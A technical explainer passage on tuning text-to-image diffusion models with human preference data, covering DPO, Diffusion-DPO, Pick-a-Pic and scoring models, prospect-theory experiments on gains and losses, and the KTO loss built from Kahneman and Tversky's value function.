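# Aligning image generators with a prospect-theory model of human preference

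## How image generators are tuned on human choices

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images, but even a program that imitates those images faithfully will produce many pictures that people dislike because they are ugly or leave out a detail of the prompt. Developers therefore often add a second, much shorter round of training on records of what people liked. This second round is called tuning, which researchers also call alignment.

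The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) sorts human preference data by form. The most common form is the preference pair, which consists of two images made for the same prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. A less common form is binary feedback, which labels a single image as desirable or undesirable.

Diffusion-KTO, a method from 2024, tunes image generators on binary feedback. It measures how much tuning has changed the generator's handling of each image, then applies a curve from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. Most of its techniques, however, come from methods that learn from comparisons between pairs of images, and nearly all the data and automatic scoring models in this research are also based on such comparisons.

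### Adding noise and taking it away

The generators in question are diffusion models. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing a little predicted noise at each of many steps. The standard recipe is that of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It begins from the other end, with a clean image $x_0$, and spoils it. Draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the image and mix the two:

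$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ runs from 1 to $T$, and $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. With their schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.95 and the noise 0.32 at step 100. By step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and at step 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006, so almost nothing of the image remains. This half of the process involves no learning. The formula gives the noisy image at any step directly, so the training program doesn't have to simulate the earlier steps.

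The neural network then gets the spoiled image $x_t$, the step number and (in a text-to-image model) the prompt $c$, and has to guess the noise. Its loss is the squared error of the guess:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

Each round of training picks an image and a step at random, draws random noise, mixes it into the image, compares the network's guess of the noise with the actual noise, and slightly adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the error.

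Many different clean images could have led to the same noisy one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best guess under this loss is therefore an average over all the noises that could have produced the noisy image. A single jump from heavy noise to a clean image gives a blur, so the generator works in small steps. It starts from pure noise, then repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise.

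In the original paper, Ho and colleagues derived their loss from a bound on the probability of the training images, then dropped the weight that the bound gives each step. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, this improved the FID (a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17, but made the bound slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per dimension. Squared noise error is therefore only loosely related to probability, which matters for all the later work that builds on this paper.

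For tuning, the trouble is that nobody can readily compute how probable a finished image is. Its probability is

$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

The same picture could have come from endlessly many sequences of half-noisy pictures, and its probability is the sum of the contributions of all of them. A differential equation offers another way to compute this probability, but Lai and colleagues describe it as computationally intensive, and training through an entire sampling run is liable to vanishing or exploding gradients. A language model can simply multiply the probabilities of a text's successive tokens, which it computes anyway. The most popular method of learning from pairs came from language modelling and requires the probability of the output.

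### From a choice to a loss

Start with the choice itself. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each output $x$ for a prompt $c$ has a hidden reward $r(c,x)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $x^w$ is the winner and $x^l$ the loser. If their rewards are equal, the winner has a 50% chance of being preferred. The chance is 73% if its reward is 1 point higher and 95% if it is 3 points higher. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

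The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to the recorded choices. It then tunes the generator by trial and error to earn a high reward without straying too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that one can skip the reward model altogether. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal:

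$$\max_{p}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning. The KL divergence is the average of $\log (p/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the tuned model's outputs, so it grows as the tuned model drifts from the reference. The factor $\beta$ (beta) sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

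Both terms are averages over the same outputs, so they fold into one:

$$r - \beta\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}} = -\beta \log\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}$$

Up to a constant, the average of the right-hand side is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $p$ and the distribution

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so $p^*$ is the best the generator can do. Now take logarithms and solve for the reward:

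$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

$Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible output and is hopeless to compute. But it is the same for both members of a pair, and Bradley-Terry looks only at the difference, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, the log of how much more probable the tuned model makes an output than the reference model does. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula and asking for the recorded choices to be as likely as possible gives the DPO loss:

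$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The change is weighted by the model's error on the pair, so it is large while the model ranks the loser higher and close to zero once the model ranks the winner well above it. Rafailov and colleagues found that their language models could degenerate without this weighting.

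A larger beta penalizes drift from the reference model more heavily, which keeps the tuned model close to it. The same beta also multiplies the implicit reward in the loss, so when beta is larger, a smaller change in the model is enough to fit a preference pair, after which the gradient from that pair shrinks.

The derivation takes the reference model as given, but in practice someone has to choose it. For language models, it is usually a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is continued ordinary training on good examples. Where no such model exists, Rafailov and colleagues first train one on the preferred outputs alone, so that the reference resembles whatever produced the pairs. In image work, SFT means training on only the preferred images with the plain noise-prediction loss, and it mostly appears as a baseline for DPO.

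### DPO without the probability

Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, extends DPO to diffusion models, and Lai and colleagues set out the derivation. The reward is assigned to a whole denoising path, from $x_T$ to $x_0$. A path's probability is easy to compute because it is a product with one factor per step, and the DPO derivation works as before with paths in place of outputs. But the dataset contains only the finished images, not the paths that produced them, so the loss has to average over every path that might have ended in each image, which brings back the earlier problem.

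Training minimizes an upper bound on the intended loss, obtained by using Jensen's inequality twice. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, and a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. The first use of the inequality moves the average over paths outside the function, so training can work with one sampled path at a time. The second applies to the steps within a path. The path's log ratio is a sum of $T$ per-step log ratios, and the inequality allows training to pick one step at random and multiply its log ratio by $T$. Lowering the bound is useful, but it is close to the intended loss only when the same image is ahead at most steps.

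There is also a substitution that isn't a bound at all. Drawing even one path that ends in a given image is hard, so training makes the noisy image with the forward recipe: take the finished picture and add noise. Since each denoising step is Gaussian, its log ratio then comes down to a difference of squared errors. Write

$$D = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

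for the tuned model's error minus the reference model's error on the same noisy image. A negative $D$ means that the tuned model has become better at denoising this picture, and it stands in for a positive implicit reward. The loss, in the form that Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, use, is

$$L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,T\,\omega_t\,(D^w - D^l)\big)\Big]$$

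with $\omega_t$ a weight for the step.

In an example with invented numbers, a person sees two images for the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk" and prefers the first. At the randomly chosen step, the reference model's squared error is 0.100 on the winner and 0.110 on the loser. The tuned model's errors are 0.096 and 0.113, so $D^w = -0.004$ and $D^l = +0.003$, and the difference $D^w - D^l$ is $-0.007$. If $\beta T\omega_t$ is 200, multiplying the difference by $-200$ gives 1.4. The sigmoid of 1.4 is 0.80, so the tuned model's implied probability for the recorded choice is 80%, and the loss is $-\log 0.80 = 0.22$.

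| State of the tuned model | Error on winner | Error on loser | Implied probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Relative push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched copy of the reference | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Better on winner, worse on loser | 0.096 | 0.113 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Worse on both | 0.103 | 0.120 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Worse on winner, better on loser | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.20 | 1.62 | 0.80 |

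In the third row, the tuned model has become worse at producing the picture the person liked. Yet its loss is the same as in the second row, because it has become even worse at producing the other picture and the loss depends only on the gap between the two.

The last column depends on the log-sigmoid around the gap. Lai and colleagues' simplified loss drops the log-sigmoid and minimises the weighted gap directly, so each pair's influence on training stays the same however well the model has already learned it. The prospect-theory methods use a different shape for this outer function.

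The reference model constrains the tuned model less than the derivation might suggest. Jiang and colleagues built a toy dataset of points on a plane in eight clusters, labelled half of the clusters good and half bad, and tuned a small diffusion model on random pairs with Diffusion-DPO. The model drifted away from the ideal result and, with long enough training, collapsed onto part of it. These data are very different from photographs, but the method failed in about the easiest setting one could construct.

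### Where the pairs come from

Most of this research trains models on Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) gathered through a free web app. A user types a prompt, gets two images, and clicks on the better one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and this continues until the user changes the prompt. Because users judge images they asked for themselves, they know what they had in mind, which a hired annotator doesn't. The team also tried showing four images at once, and two images without the option of a tie, but two images with ties gave the best engagement and the best agreement between raters.

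At the time of the paper, the app had collected 968,965 judgements from 6,394 users. Later work mostly uses the second version of the dataset. *FestDPO* (2026) reports that this version has 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts, about 14 pairs per prompt. Jiang and colleagues round the number of pairs to 900,000, while Kirstain and colleagues report more than a million examples. Ties probably explain much of the difference.

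In this collection, the winner of each comparison stays on the screen, so one image can appear in several consecutive pairs and win several times before a new image beats it. The same image is then recorded as preferred in one pair and rejected in the next. This is harmless for a loss on pairs, but it makes it harder to label each image simply as good or bad.

The images also come from several generators: Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5) and variants of the larger Stable Diffusion XL. The app varied the guidance scale, a sampling setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. Users usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal to Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a guidance scale of 9 to one of 3. The labels therefore partly reflect which generator or setting produced the image.

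Tuning plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 on this dataset therefore means training it on pictures made by other, often stronger models. Simply imitating the winning pictures could improve it a good deal without any theory of preference, so a comparison has to include SFT to separate the effect of imitation from that of the preference method.

### The automatic judges

Asking people to compare the outputs of every tuned model is slow, so researchers rely on scoring models, which are trained to predict how much people would like an image. Papers usually turn the scores into a win rate, the share of prompts on which the scoring model rates one method's image above another's. Five scoring models are in common use, and they learned quite different things.

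CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, so it gives a high score to a picture that fits the prompt, even if people would find the picture unappealing. The LAION aesthetics predictor instead scores how good a picture looks, without using the prompt. It takes CLIP's image features as input and was trained on people's ratings of how good pictures look.

The other three learned from comparisons. Kirstain and colleagues made PickScore by fine-tuning a CLIP model on Pick-a-Pic, with a loss that favors a higher score for the chosen image, or equal scores in a tie. HPS v2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP model. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced its training data, which contain 798,090 human choices on 433,760 pairs of images. Its makers selected the prompts and images to avoid the biases of earlier collections. *ImageReward* (2023) describes a scoring model trained on rankings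 by expert annotators, who first rated each image for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness.

Kirstain and colleagues tested several scoring models on held-out choices from Pick-a-Pic, giving half a point where either the user or the model, but not both, called a tie. Random guessing scores 56.8% on this measure. The aesthetics predictor also scored 56.8%, CLIP 60.8%, ImageReward 61.1%, the first version of HPS 66.7% and PickScore 70.5%. The paper claims superhuman performance because human "experts" scored 68.0%. According to a footnote, these experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the original users had wanted. The comparison therefore shows only that PickScore predicted users' choices 2.5 points better than people who lacked that information.

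PickScore works for choosing between images. When the team generated several variants for a prompt and kept the one with the highest PickScore, human raters preferred it to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. The team also noticed that selecting by PickScore often gives a prettier image than selecting by CLIP, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt.

Using PickScore to grade a generator tuned on Pick-a-Pic is circular, because PickScore was trained on the same dataset. A high win rate under PickScore shows that the generator learned the preferences in that dataset, but is weaker evidence that people in general would like the pictures more. A high win rate under HPS v2 or ImageReward is stronger evidence of this, because both were trained on other people's judgements.

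Win rates from different papers are also hard to compare. *FestDPO* uses all 500 test prompts of Pick-a-Pic v2, while Jiang and colleagues report 424 for the test split of the same dataset. The baselines matter too, because a win rate over the untuned generator measures something different from a win rate over a rival method.

### What a pair costs and what it leaves out

Each pair requires two images generated from the same prompt and a person to compare them. ImageReward's annotation took two months and produced 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts, even though annotators ranked images, which yields many pairs at once. Pick-a-Pic's labels were free, but collecting them required running a public image generator. Liu and colleagues cite the cost of human annotation as one reason developers have turned to feedback from AI systems. Much of the feedback people give in ordinary use of image generators,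 such as a thumbs-up, applies to a single image, so a loss defined on pairs cannot use it.

The more basic problem is that a choice between two images doesn't show whether either is good. Suppose one image has melted faces and the other has melted faces and the wrong number of people. If the user clicks on the first, it is recorded as the winner, and training makes the generator more likely to produce it relative to the second. Likewise, when both images are excellent, one is still recorded as the loser. Letting users declare a tie doesn't help, because a tie between two excellent images looks the same in the data as a tie between two bad ones.

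More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the overall level of quality for a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same choices if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, so no loss function can recover that level from comparisons alone. Annotators can supply it by rating images one by one, as ImageReward's annotators did before ranking them. Binary feedback gives a coarse version of it, provided that the person labelling judges each image by itself.

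### Newer generators

Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022 and no longer represents current generators, but it remains a standard test model because it takes little compute to tune and every earlier method has results on it. Jiang and colleagues still ran their 2026 experiments on it and on Stable Diffusion XL.

Many newer image generators use flow matching. The network learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which each partly noisy image should move, and the generator follows that velocity from noise to picture. Lai and colleagues show that velocity prediction and noise prediction describe the same underlying process, so a loss written in noise errors has a counterpart in velocity errors.

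Tuning has also shifted towards online reinforcement learning. Diffusion-DPO is an offline method, because its pairs are fixed before training starts. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) surveys online methods, in which the generator produces new images during training and a reward function, often a learned model of human preferences, scores them. In GRPO, a popular variant, the generator makes a group of images for the same prompt and is trained to favour those that score above the group's average. The survey counts 13 papers on reinforcement learning for visual generation in 2019–2020 and 91 from 2024 to the end of July 2025.

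Offline tuning on pairs is still used. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied Diffusion-DPO to their large base models, and *FestDPO*, from September 2026, adapts DPO to generators that need only a few steps. But when Stable Diffusion 1.5 is tuned on a fixed set of pairs, a weak generator is learning from pictures that are often better than its own. A current generator has less to gain from that kind of data.

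## What experiments with gambles showed about gains and losses

The curve that Diffusion-KTO borrows comes from experiments in which people chose between gambles for money. In the 1970s, economists mostly explained such choices with expected utility theory. In that theory, a person assigns a utility to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the gamble with the highest sum. The utility depends on the person's total wealth after the gamble, not on whether they gained or lost money. Economists usually also assumed that people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure outcome to a gamble of equal expected value. In the theory, this corresponds to a concave utility function, where each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before.

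Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, reported a series of choices that don't fit this account. They gave students and university faculty short questionnaires about imaginary gambles in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family had a net income of about 3,000 pounds a month. In three of the problems, 95 people chose as follows:

| The choice | Took the riskier option | Took the safer option |
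|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4,000, or 3,000 for sure | 20% | 80% |
| 20% chance of winning 4,000, or 25% chance of winning 3,000 | 65% | 35% |
| 80% chance of losing 4,000, or a sure loss of 3,000 | 92% | 8% |

The choice between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000 is the choice in the top row with both probabilities divided by four. Under expected utility, this change can't alter anyone's preference. If winning nothing has zero utility, choosing the sure 3,000 implies that its utility is more than 0.8 times that of 4,000, while preferring the 20% chance of 4,000 implies that it is less. Kahneman and Tversky named this reversal the certainty effect, because people give extra weight to an outcome they are sure to get.

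The bottom row keeps the amounts and odds of the top row but changes the gains to losses. Nearly everyone gambles, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average and the sure option loses only 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky called this reversal the reflection effect. It also appeared when neither option was certain. When 66 respondents were offered a 90% chance of winning 3,000 or a 45% chance of winning 6,000, 86% chose the 90% chance. When the same amounts were losses, 92% chose the 45% chance of losing 6,000.

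When the team reduced those probabilities to 0.2% and 0.1%, the preferences reversed, and 73% of people chose the larger prize while 70% chose the smaller loss. A value curve that is concave for gains predicts the opposite choice for the prizes, because it makes 6,000 worth less than twice as much as 3,000, and the smaller prize was twice as likely. Prospect theory therefore uses one function for the value of gains and losses and another for probabilities.

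### Measuring the curve

The usually quoted numbers for the value function come from a later and much smaller experiment. For *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford who had no special training in decision theory. Each student attended three one-hour sessions, several days apart, and received a flat $25.

The computer showed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of winning 150 dollars and a 75% chance of winning 50, next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each sure amount. A second list then covered a narrower range. The gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount worth as much to the student as the gamble, is the midpoint between the lowest sure amount the student accepted and the highest one they rejected. Students did not have to name a price themselves. The main set had 28 gambles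 with gains and 28 with losses.

An even chance of winning 100 dollars or nothing had a median certainty equivalent of 36 dollars, well below its expected value of 50. An even chance of losing 100 was as bad as a sure loss of 42. So the students were risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses. Both attitudes reversed when the chance was only 5%. The chance of winning 100 was then worth 14 dollars, and the chance of losing 100 was as bad as a sure loss of 8. Of the 25 students, 22 showed this full fourfold pattern. Individual answers were noisy, though, and certainty equivalents for the same gamble in different sessions had an average correlation of only 0.55.

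None of these 56 gambles combines a gain with a loss, so they can't show how people trade one against the other. For that, Tversky and Kahneman added eight problems. In four of them, they varied the possible gain in an even gamble until the student would accept it:

| Possible loss (dollars) | Median gain needed | Gain divided by loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 61 | 2.44 |
| 50 | 101 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 202 | 2.02 |
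| 150 | 280 | 1.87 |

They then fitted a value function made of two power curves, one on each side of zero:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{\alpha} & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the gain or loss. They estimated the parameters separately for each student. The median $\alpha$ was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median $\lambda$ was 2.25.

With these values, a gain of 100 is worth $100^{0.88} \approx 57.5$, and a loss of 100 is worth $-2.25 \times 57.5 \approx -129.5$. Ignoring probability weighting, a 50-50 gamble with a possible loss of 100 needs a possible gain of about 251 to balance it, since $251^{0.88} \approx 129.5$.

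The students asked for a median of only 202. The formula also implies a ratio of 2.51 at every stake, while the students' ratio fell as the stakes rose. The formula is a convenient summary of 25 people's choices, and Tversky and Kahneman put more weight on the general shape of the curve than on the parameters. The tuning methods keep that shape but replace the power curves with a logistic function.

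### Three separate features

The value function combines three ideas that are easy to confuse.

Reference dependence means that people judge an outcome as a change from some reference point, not as a level of wealth. In the formula, $x$ therefore stands for a gain or loss.

Diminishing sensitivity means that a change matters less the further it is from the reference point. The difference between winning 100 and 200 feels larger than the difference between winning 1,100 and 1,200, and the same holds for losses. This makes the curve concave for gains and convex for losses, giving it an S shape. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much the curve bends. At 0.88 the bend is slight, and doubling a gain multiplies its value by 1.84.

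Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. The coefficient $\lambda$ controls how much more. Loss aversion makes the curve steeper below zero than above, whether or not either side is curved.

Changing one parameter at a time shows how the parameters differ. The last column gives the sure gain worth as much as an even chance of winning 200 or nothing, again without probability weighting.

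| Value function | Gain needed to offset an even chance of losing 100 | Sure gain equal to an even chance of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.88$, $\lambda = 2.25$ | 251 | 91 |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda = 2.25$ (loss aversion only) | 225 | 100 |
| $\alpha = 0.88$, $\lambda = 1$ (diminishing sensitivity only) | 100 | 91 |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ (neither) | 100 | 100 |

Loss aversion has no effect on a choice between two gains, so a person can be risk averse about gains without being loss averse. Someone who turns down an even chance of winning or losing 100 may also have a value function with no kink at zero.

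The other four of the eight added problems directly test reference dependence. In one, students compared an even chance of losing 20 dollars or winning 50 with an even chance of losing 50 or winning some larger amount. They wanted 62 dollars more of possible gain to accept 30 dollars more of possible loss. Tversky and Kahneman then added 70 dollars to every fixed outcome, so that the choice was between an even chance of winning 50 or 120 and an even chance of winning 20 or some larger amount. Now the students wanted only 29 dollars more in the higher outcome to make up for 30 dollars less in the lower one. Expected utility theory does not explain this well, because an extra 70 dollars hardly changes a person's total wealth. In prospect theory, the extra money matters because it turns the losses into gains.

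### How people weight probabilities

The second part of prospect theory replaces each probability with a decision weight. For gains, Tversky and Kahneman used

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

with a median $\gamma$ of 0.61. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the gamma in Diffusion-KTO.) They used the same formula for losses, with a median parameter of 0.69. For gains, the formula gives these weights:

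| Probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

People overweight small chances and underweight moderate and large ones. This helps explain why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and insurance. The 1979 theory transformed each outcome's probability separately, so it could predict that people would choose a gamble plainly worse than another. The 1992 version avoids this by transforming cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least a given amount.

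Much of the risk aversion in the experiment comes from the decision weights. An even chance of winning 100 dollars has an expected value of 50 dollars. The curvature of the value function alone lowers its certainty equivalent to about 45 dollars. Adding the decision weight of 0.42 lowers it to about 37, close to the 36 that the students gave. So a method that uses the value function without the weighting function leaves out the larger source of risk aversion in this gamble.

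### Do the choices replicate?

In *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated 17 of the 1979 problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting the amounts to suit current local money. In the pooled data, 16 of the 17 problems matched the original result, as did 12 of the 13 contrasts, the comparisons between problems that the original argument relies on. However, 77% of the country-level effects were smaller than in 1979.

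The reflection effect replicated least often, 73% of the time across its contrasts and all the countries, while the other five effects in the study replicated in every country. In the one contrast that failed in the pooled data, people split almost evenly on both the gains and the losses versions, so there was no preference to reverse. This matters for the S shape because the reflection effect is a large part of the evidence that the curve bends in opposite directions for gains and losses.

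The study also reports that prospect theory can account for 91% of the choices and expected utility theory for 44%. This comparison favours prospect theory because it is more flexible and the researchers counted every choice that fits expected utility as fitting prospect theory too. The 47% of choices that only prospect theory explains is a more informative figure. The patterns also describe groups better than individuals, as people most often made five such choices out of 13 contrasts.

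Accounts of this replication can confuse the features of the value function. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*, a press release about the study, defines loss aversion as preferring small guaranteed outcomes to larger risky ones, which is risk aversion. The journal article itself defines the reflection effect backwards, with people seeking risk for gains and avoiding it for losses. The study tested six effects, but loss aversion wasn't one of them, and Ruggeri and colleagues say that their results don't answer all the criticisms of it. Some critics, for instance, explain the behaviour attributed to loss aversion by a preference for leaving things as they are.

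### How strong is loss aversion?

The coefficient of 2.25 is relatively high. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The blog post *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (Healthcare Economist, 2024) reports lower figures from two earlier meta-analyses. One estimated 1.31 from 17 studies of gain-loss lotteries, and the other estimated 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of consumers' brand choices.

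With an exponent of 0.88 and a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.955, it takes a gain of about 214 to offset an even chance of losing 100. If the coefficient is 1.31 and the exponent stays the same, it takes a gain of about 136.

It is also unclear how many people are loss averse. Laboratory studies, mostly with students, have typically found that 70–90% of participants are. But representative surveys of about 3,000 people in the US, with real money at stake, found that around half would accept gambles that include a possible loss and have a negative expected value. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may explain why studies of students find so much of it. This pattern would also make 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford a poor sample for estimating how strongly people in general react to losses.

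Researchers have also disagreed about whether real payments matter, since the 1979 choices were imaginary and the 1992 students received the same fee whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman replied that experiments with and without payment give similar results. In their most striking example, students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session and still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. Those gambles offered only prizes, so they support probability weighting but don't test loss aversion at high stakes.

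### From money to pictures

All of these estimates depend on the gains and losses being amounts of money. Money gives the curve a horizontal axis with a known scale, so the experimenter knows when one loss is exactly twice another. Whether the curve is concave or convex depends on that scale, because stretching the axis unevenly can remove a bend or reverse it. Pictures have no agreed unit of quality, so "concave for gains" has no definite meaning for them until someone chooses a number to represent how good a picture is.

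Money also has an obvious reference point, which is neither winning nor losing anything. For a picture, the reference point might be the user's expectations, the last image they saw, or the generator's typical output, and each would sort the same images into gains and losses differently. Prospect theory doesn't settle which is right. Tversky and Kahneman assume that people frame a problem as gains and losses before they value it, and note that there is no formal theory of this framing.

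The participants also chose between gambles with stated odds, before knowing the outcome. A person who gives a picture a thumbs-down has already seen it and faces no gamble, so risk aversion and probability weighting don't directly apply. Kahneman and Tversky also found the certainty effect in one pair of problems with holidays instead of money as prizes, but that is again evidence about probabilities. The studies of brand choice are closer to a judgement of taste, and their estimates of loss aversion are well below 2.25. None of these experiments measured whether a bad picture bothers people more than an equally good one pleases them.

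## Turning the value function into a training loss for language models

Texts, like pictures, have no agreed unit of quality to use as the input to a value function. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead used a number that a language model can compute for any text. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), tunes a model on replies that are each labeled desirable or undesirable.

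### The outcome and the reference point

KTO's outcome is the implicit reward from DPO:

$$r(c,x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and $x$ is the reply. The implicit reward is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. If tuning makes each token in a 100-token reply 10% more probable, the implicit reward is $100 \times \log 1.1 \approx 9.5$ nats.

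Unlike the money in the gambles, the implicit reward is a property of the model, and the person who labels a reply never sees it. Ethayarajh and colleagues connect this reward to quality through the DPO derivation, but the connection holds only when the model is perfectly tuned.

The reference point is the KL divergence between the tuned model and the reference model:

$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big[r(c,x')\big]$$

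The reference point is the average implicit reward of the replies that the tuned model would currently write to the prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a reply against everything else the model might have written, but they did not test this on people.

For stability, training treats $z_0$ as a constant when computing the gradient. The paper's intuition for $z_0$ is that if the model bluntly raises the probability of a desirable reply, the KL divergence also rises and cancels the progress, so the model has to learn exactly what makes the reply good. But with $z_0$ held constant, the gradient never directs the model towards a lower KL divergence. A higher $z_0$ only changes how strongly each example affects the update.

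### Why the curve is logistic

The 1992 value function raises a gain $z$ to the power 0.88. Its slope is $0.88\,z^{-0.12}$, which becomes infinite as $z$ approaches zero. Training starts exactly there, because the tuned model begins as a copy of the reference and every implicit reward is zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues found the exponent numerically unstable and replaced the power curve with the logistic function $\sigma$, which is also concave above the reference point and convex below it. The value of a reply is then

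$$v(c,x) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the reply is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda - v(c,x)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, depending on the label. Subtracting the value from $\lambda$ only keeps the loss from going below zero.

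The table gives invented cases with $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 5$ and both weights equal to 1. The last column is the slope of the logistic curve, which sets how strongly each example affects the model's update.

| Label | Implicit reward | Value | Loss | Relative push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Desirable | 15 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Desirable | 45 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
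| Desirable | −35 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Undesirable | 15 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Undesirable | −5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

A desirable reply at −35 is a bad failure, since tuning has made a good reply far less probable. Yet KTO pushes on it as weakly as on the reply at 45, which the model has already learned. In DPO, by contrast, a winner that trails its loser by the same 40 nats gets a relative push of 0.98, close to the maximum.

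Ethayarajh and colleagues describe beta as the degree of risk aversion. Although training involves no gambles, the curve affects how training spreads its effort over examples. Raising two desirable replies 10 nats above the reference point gives a total value of 1.46, while raising one by 20 and leaving the other at the reference point gives 1.38, so the loss favours even progress above the reference point. Below it, two replies at −10 have a total value of 0.54, while one at −20 and one at zero have 0.62, so the loss favours bringing one reply up to the reference point even if the other falls further below it.

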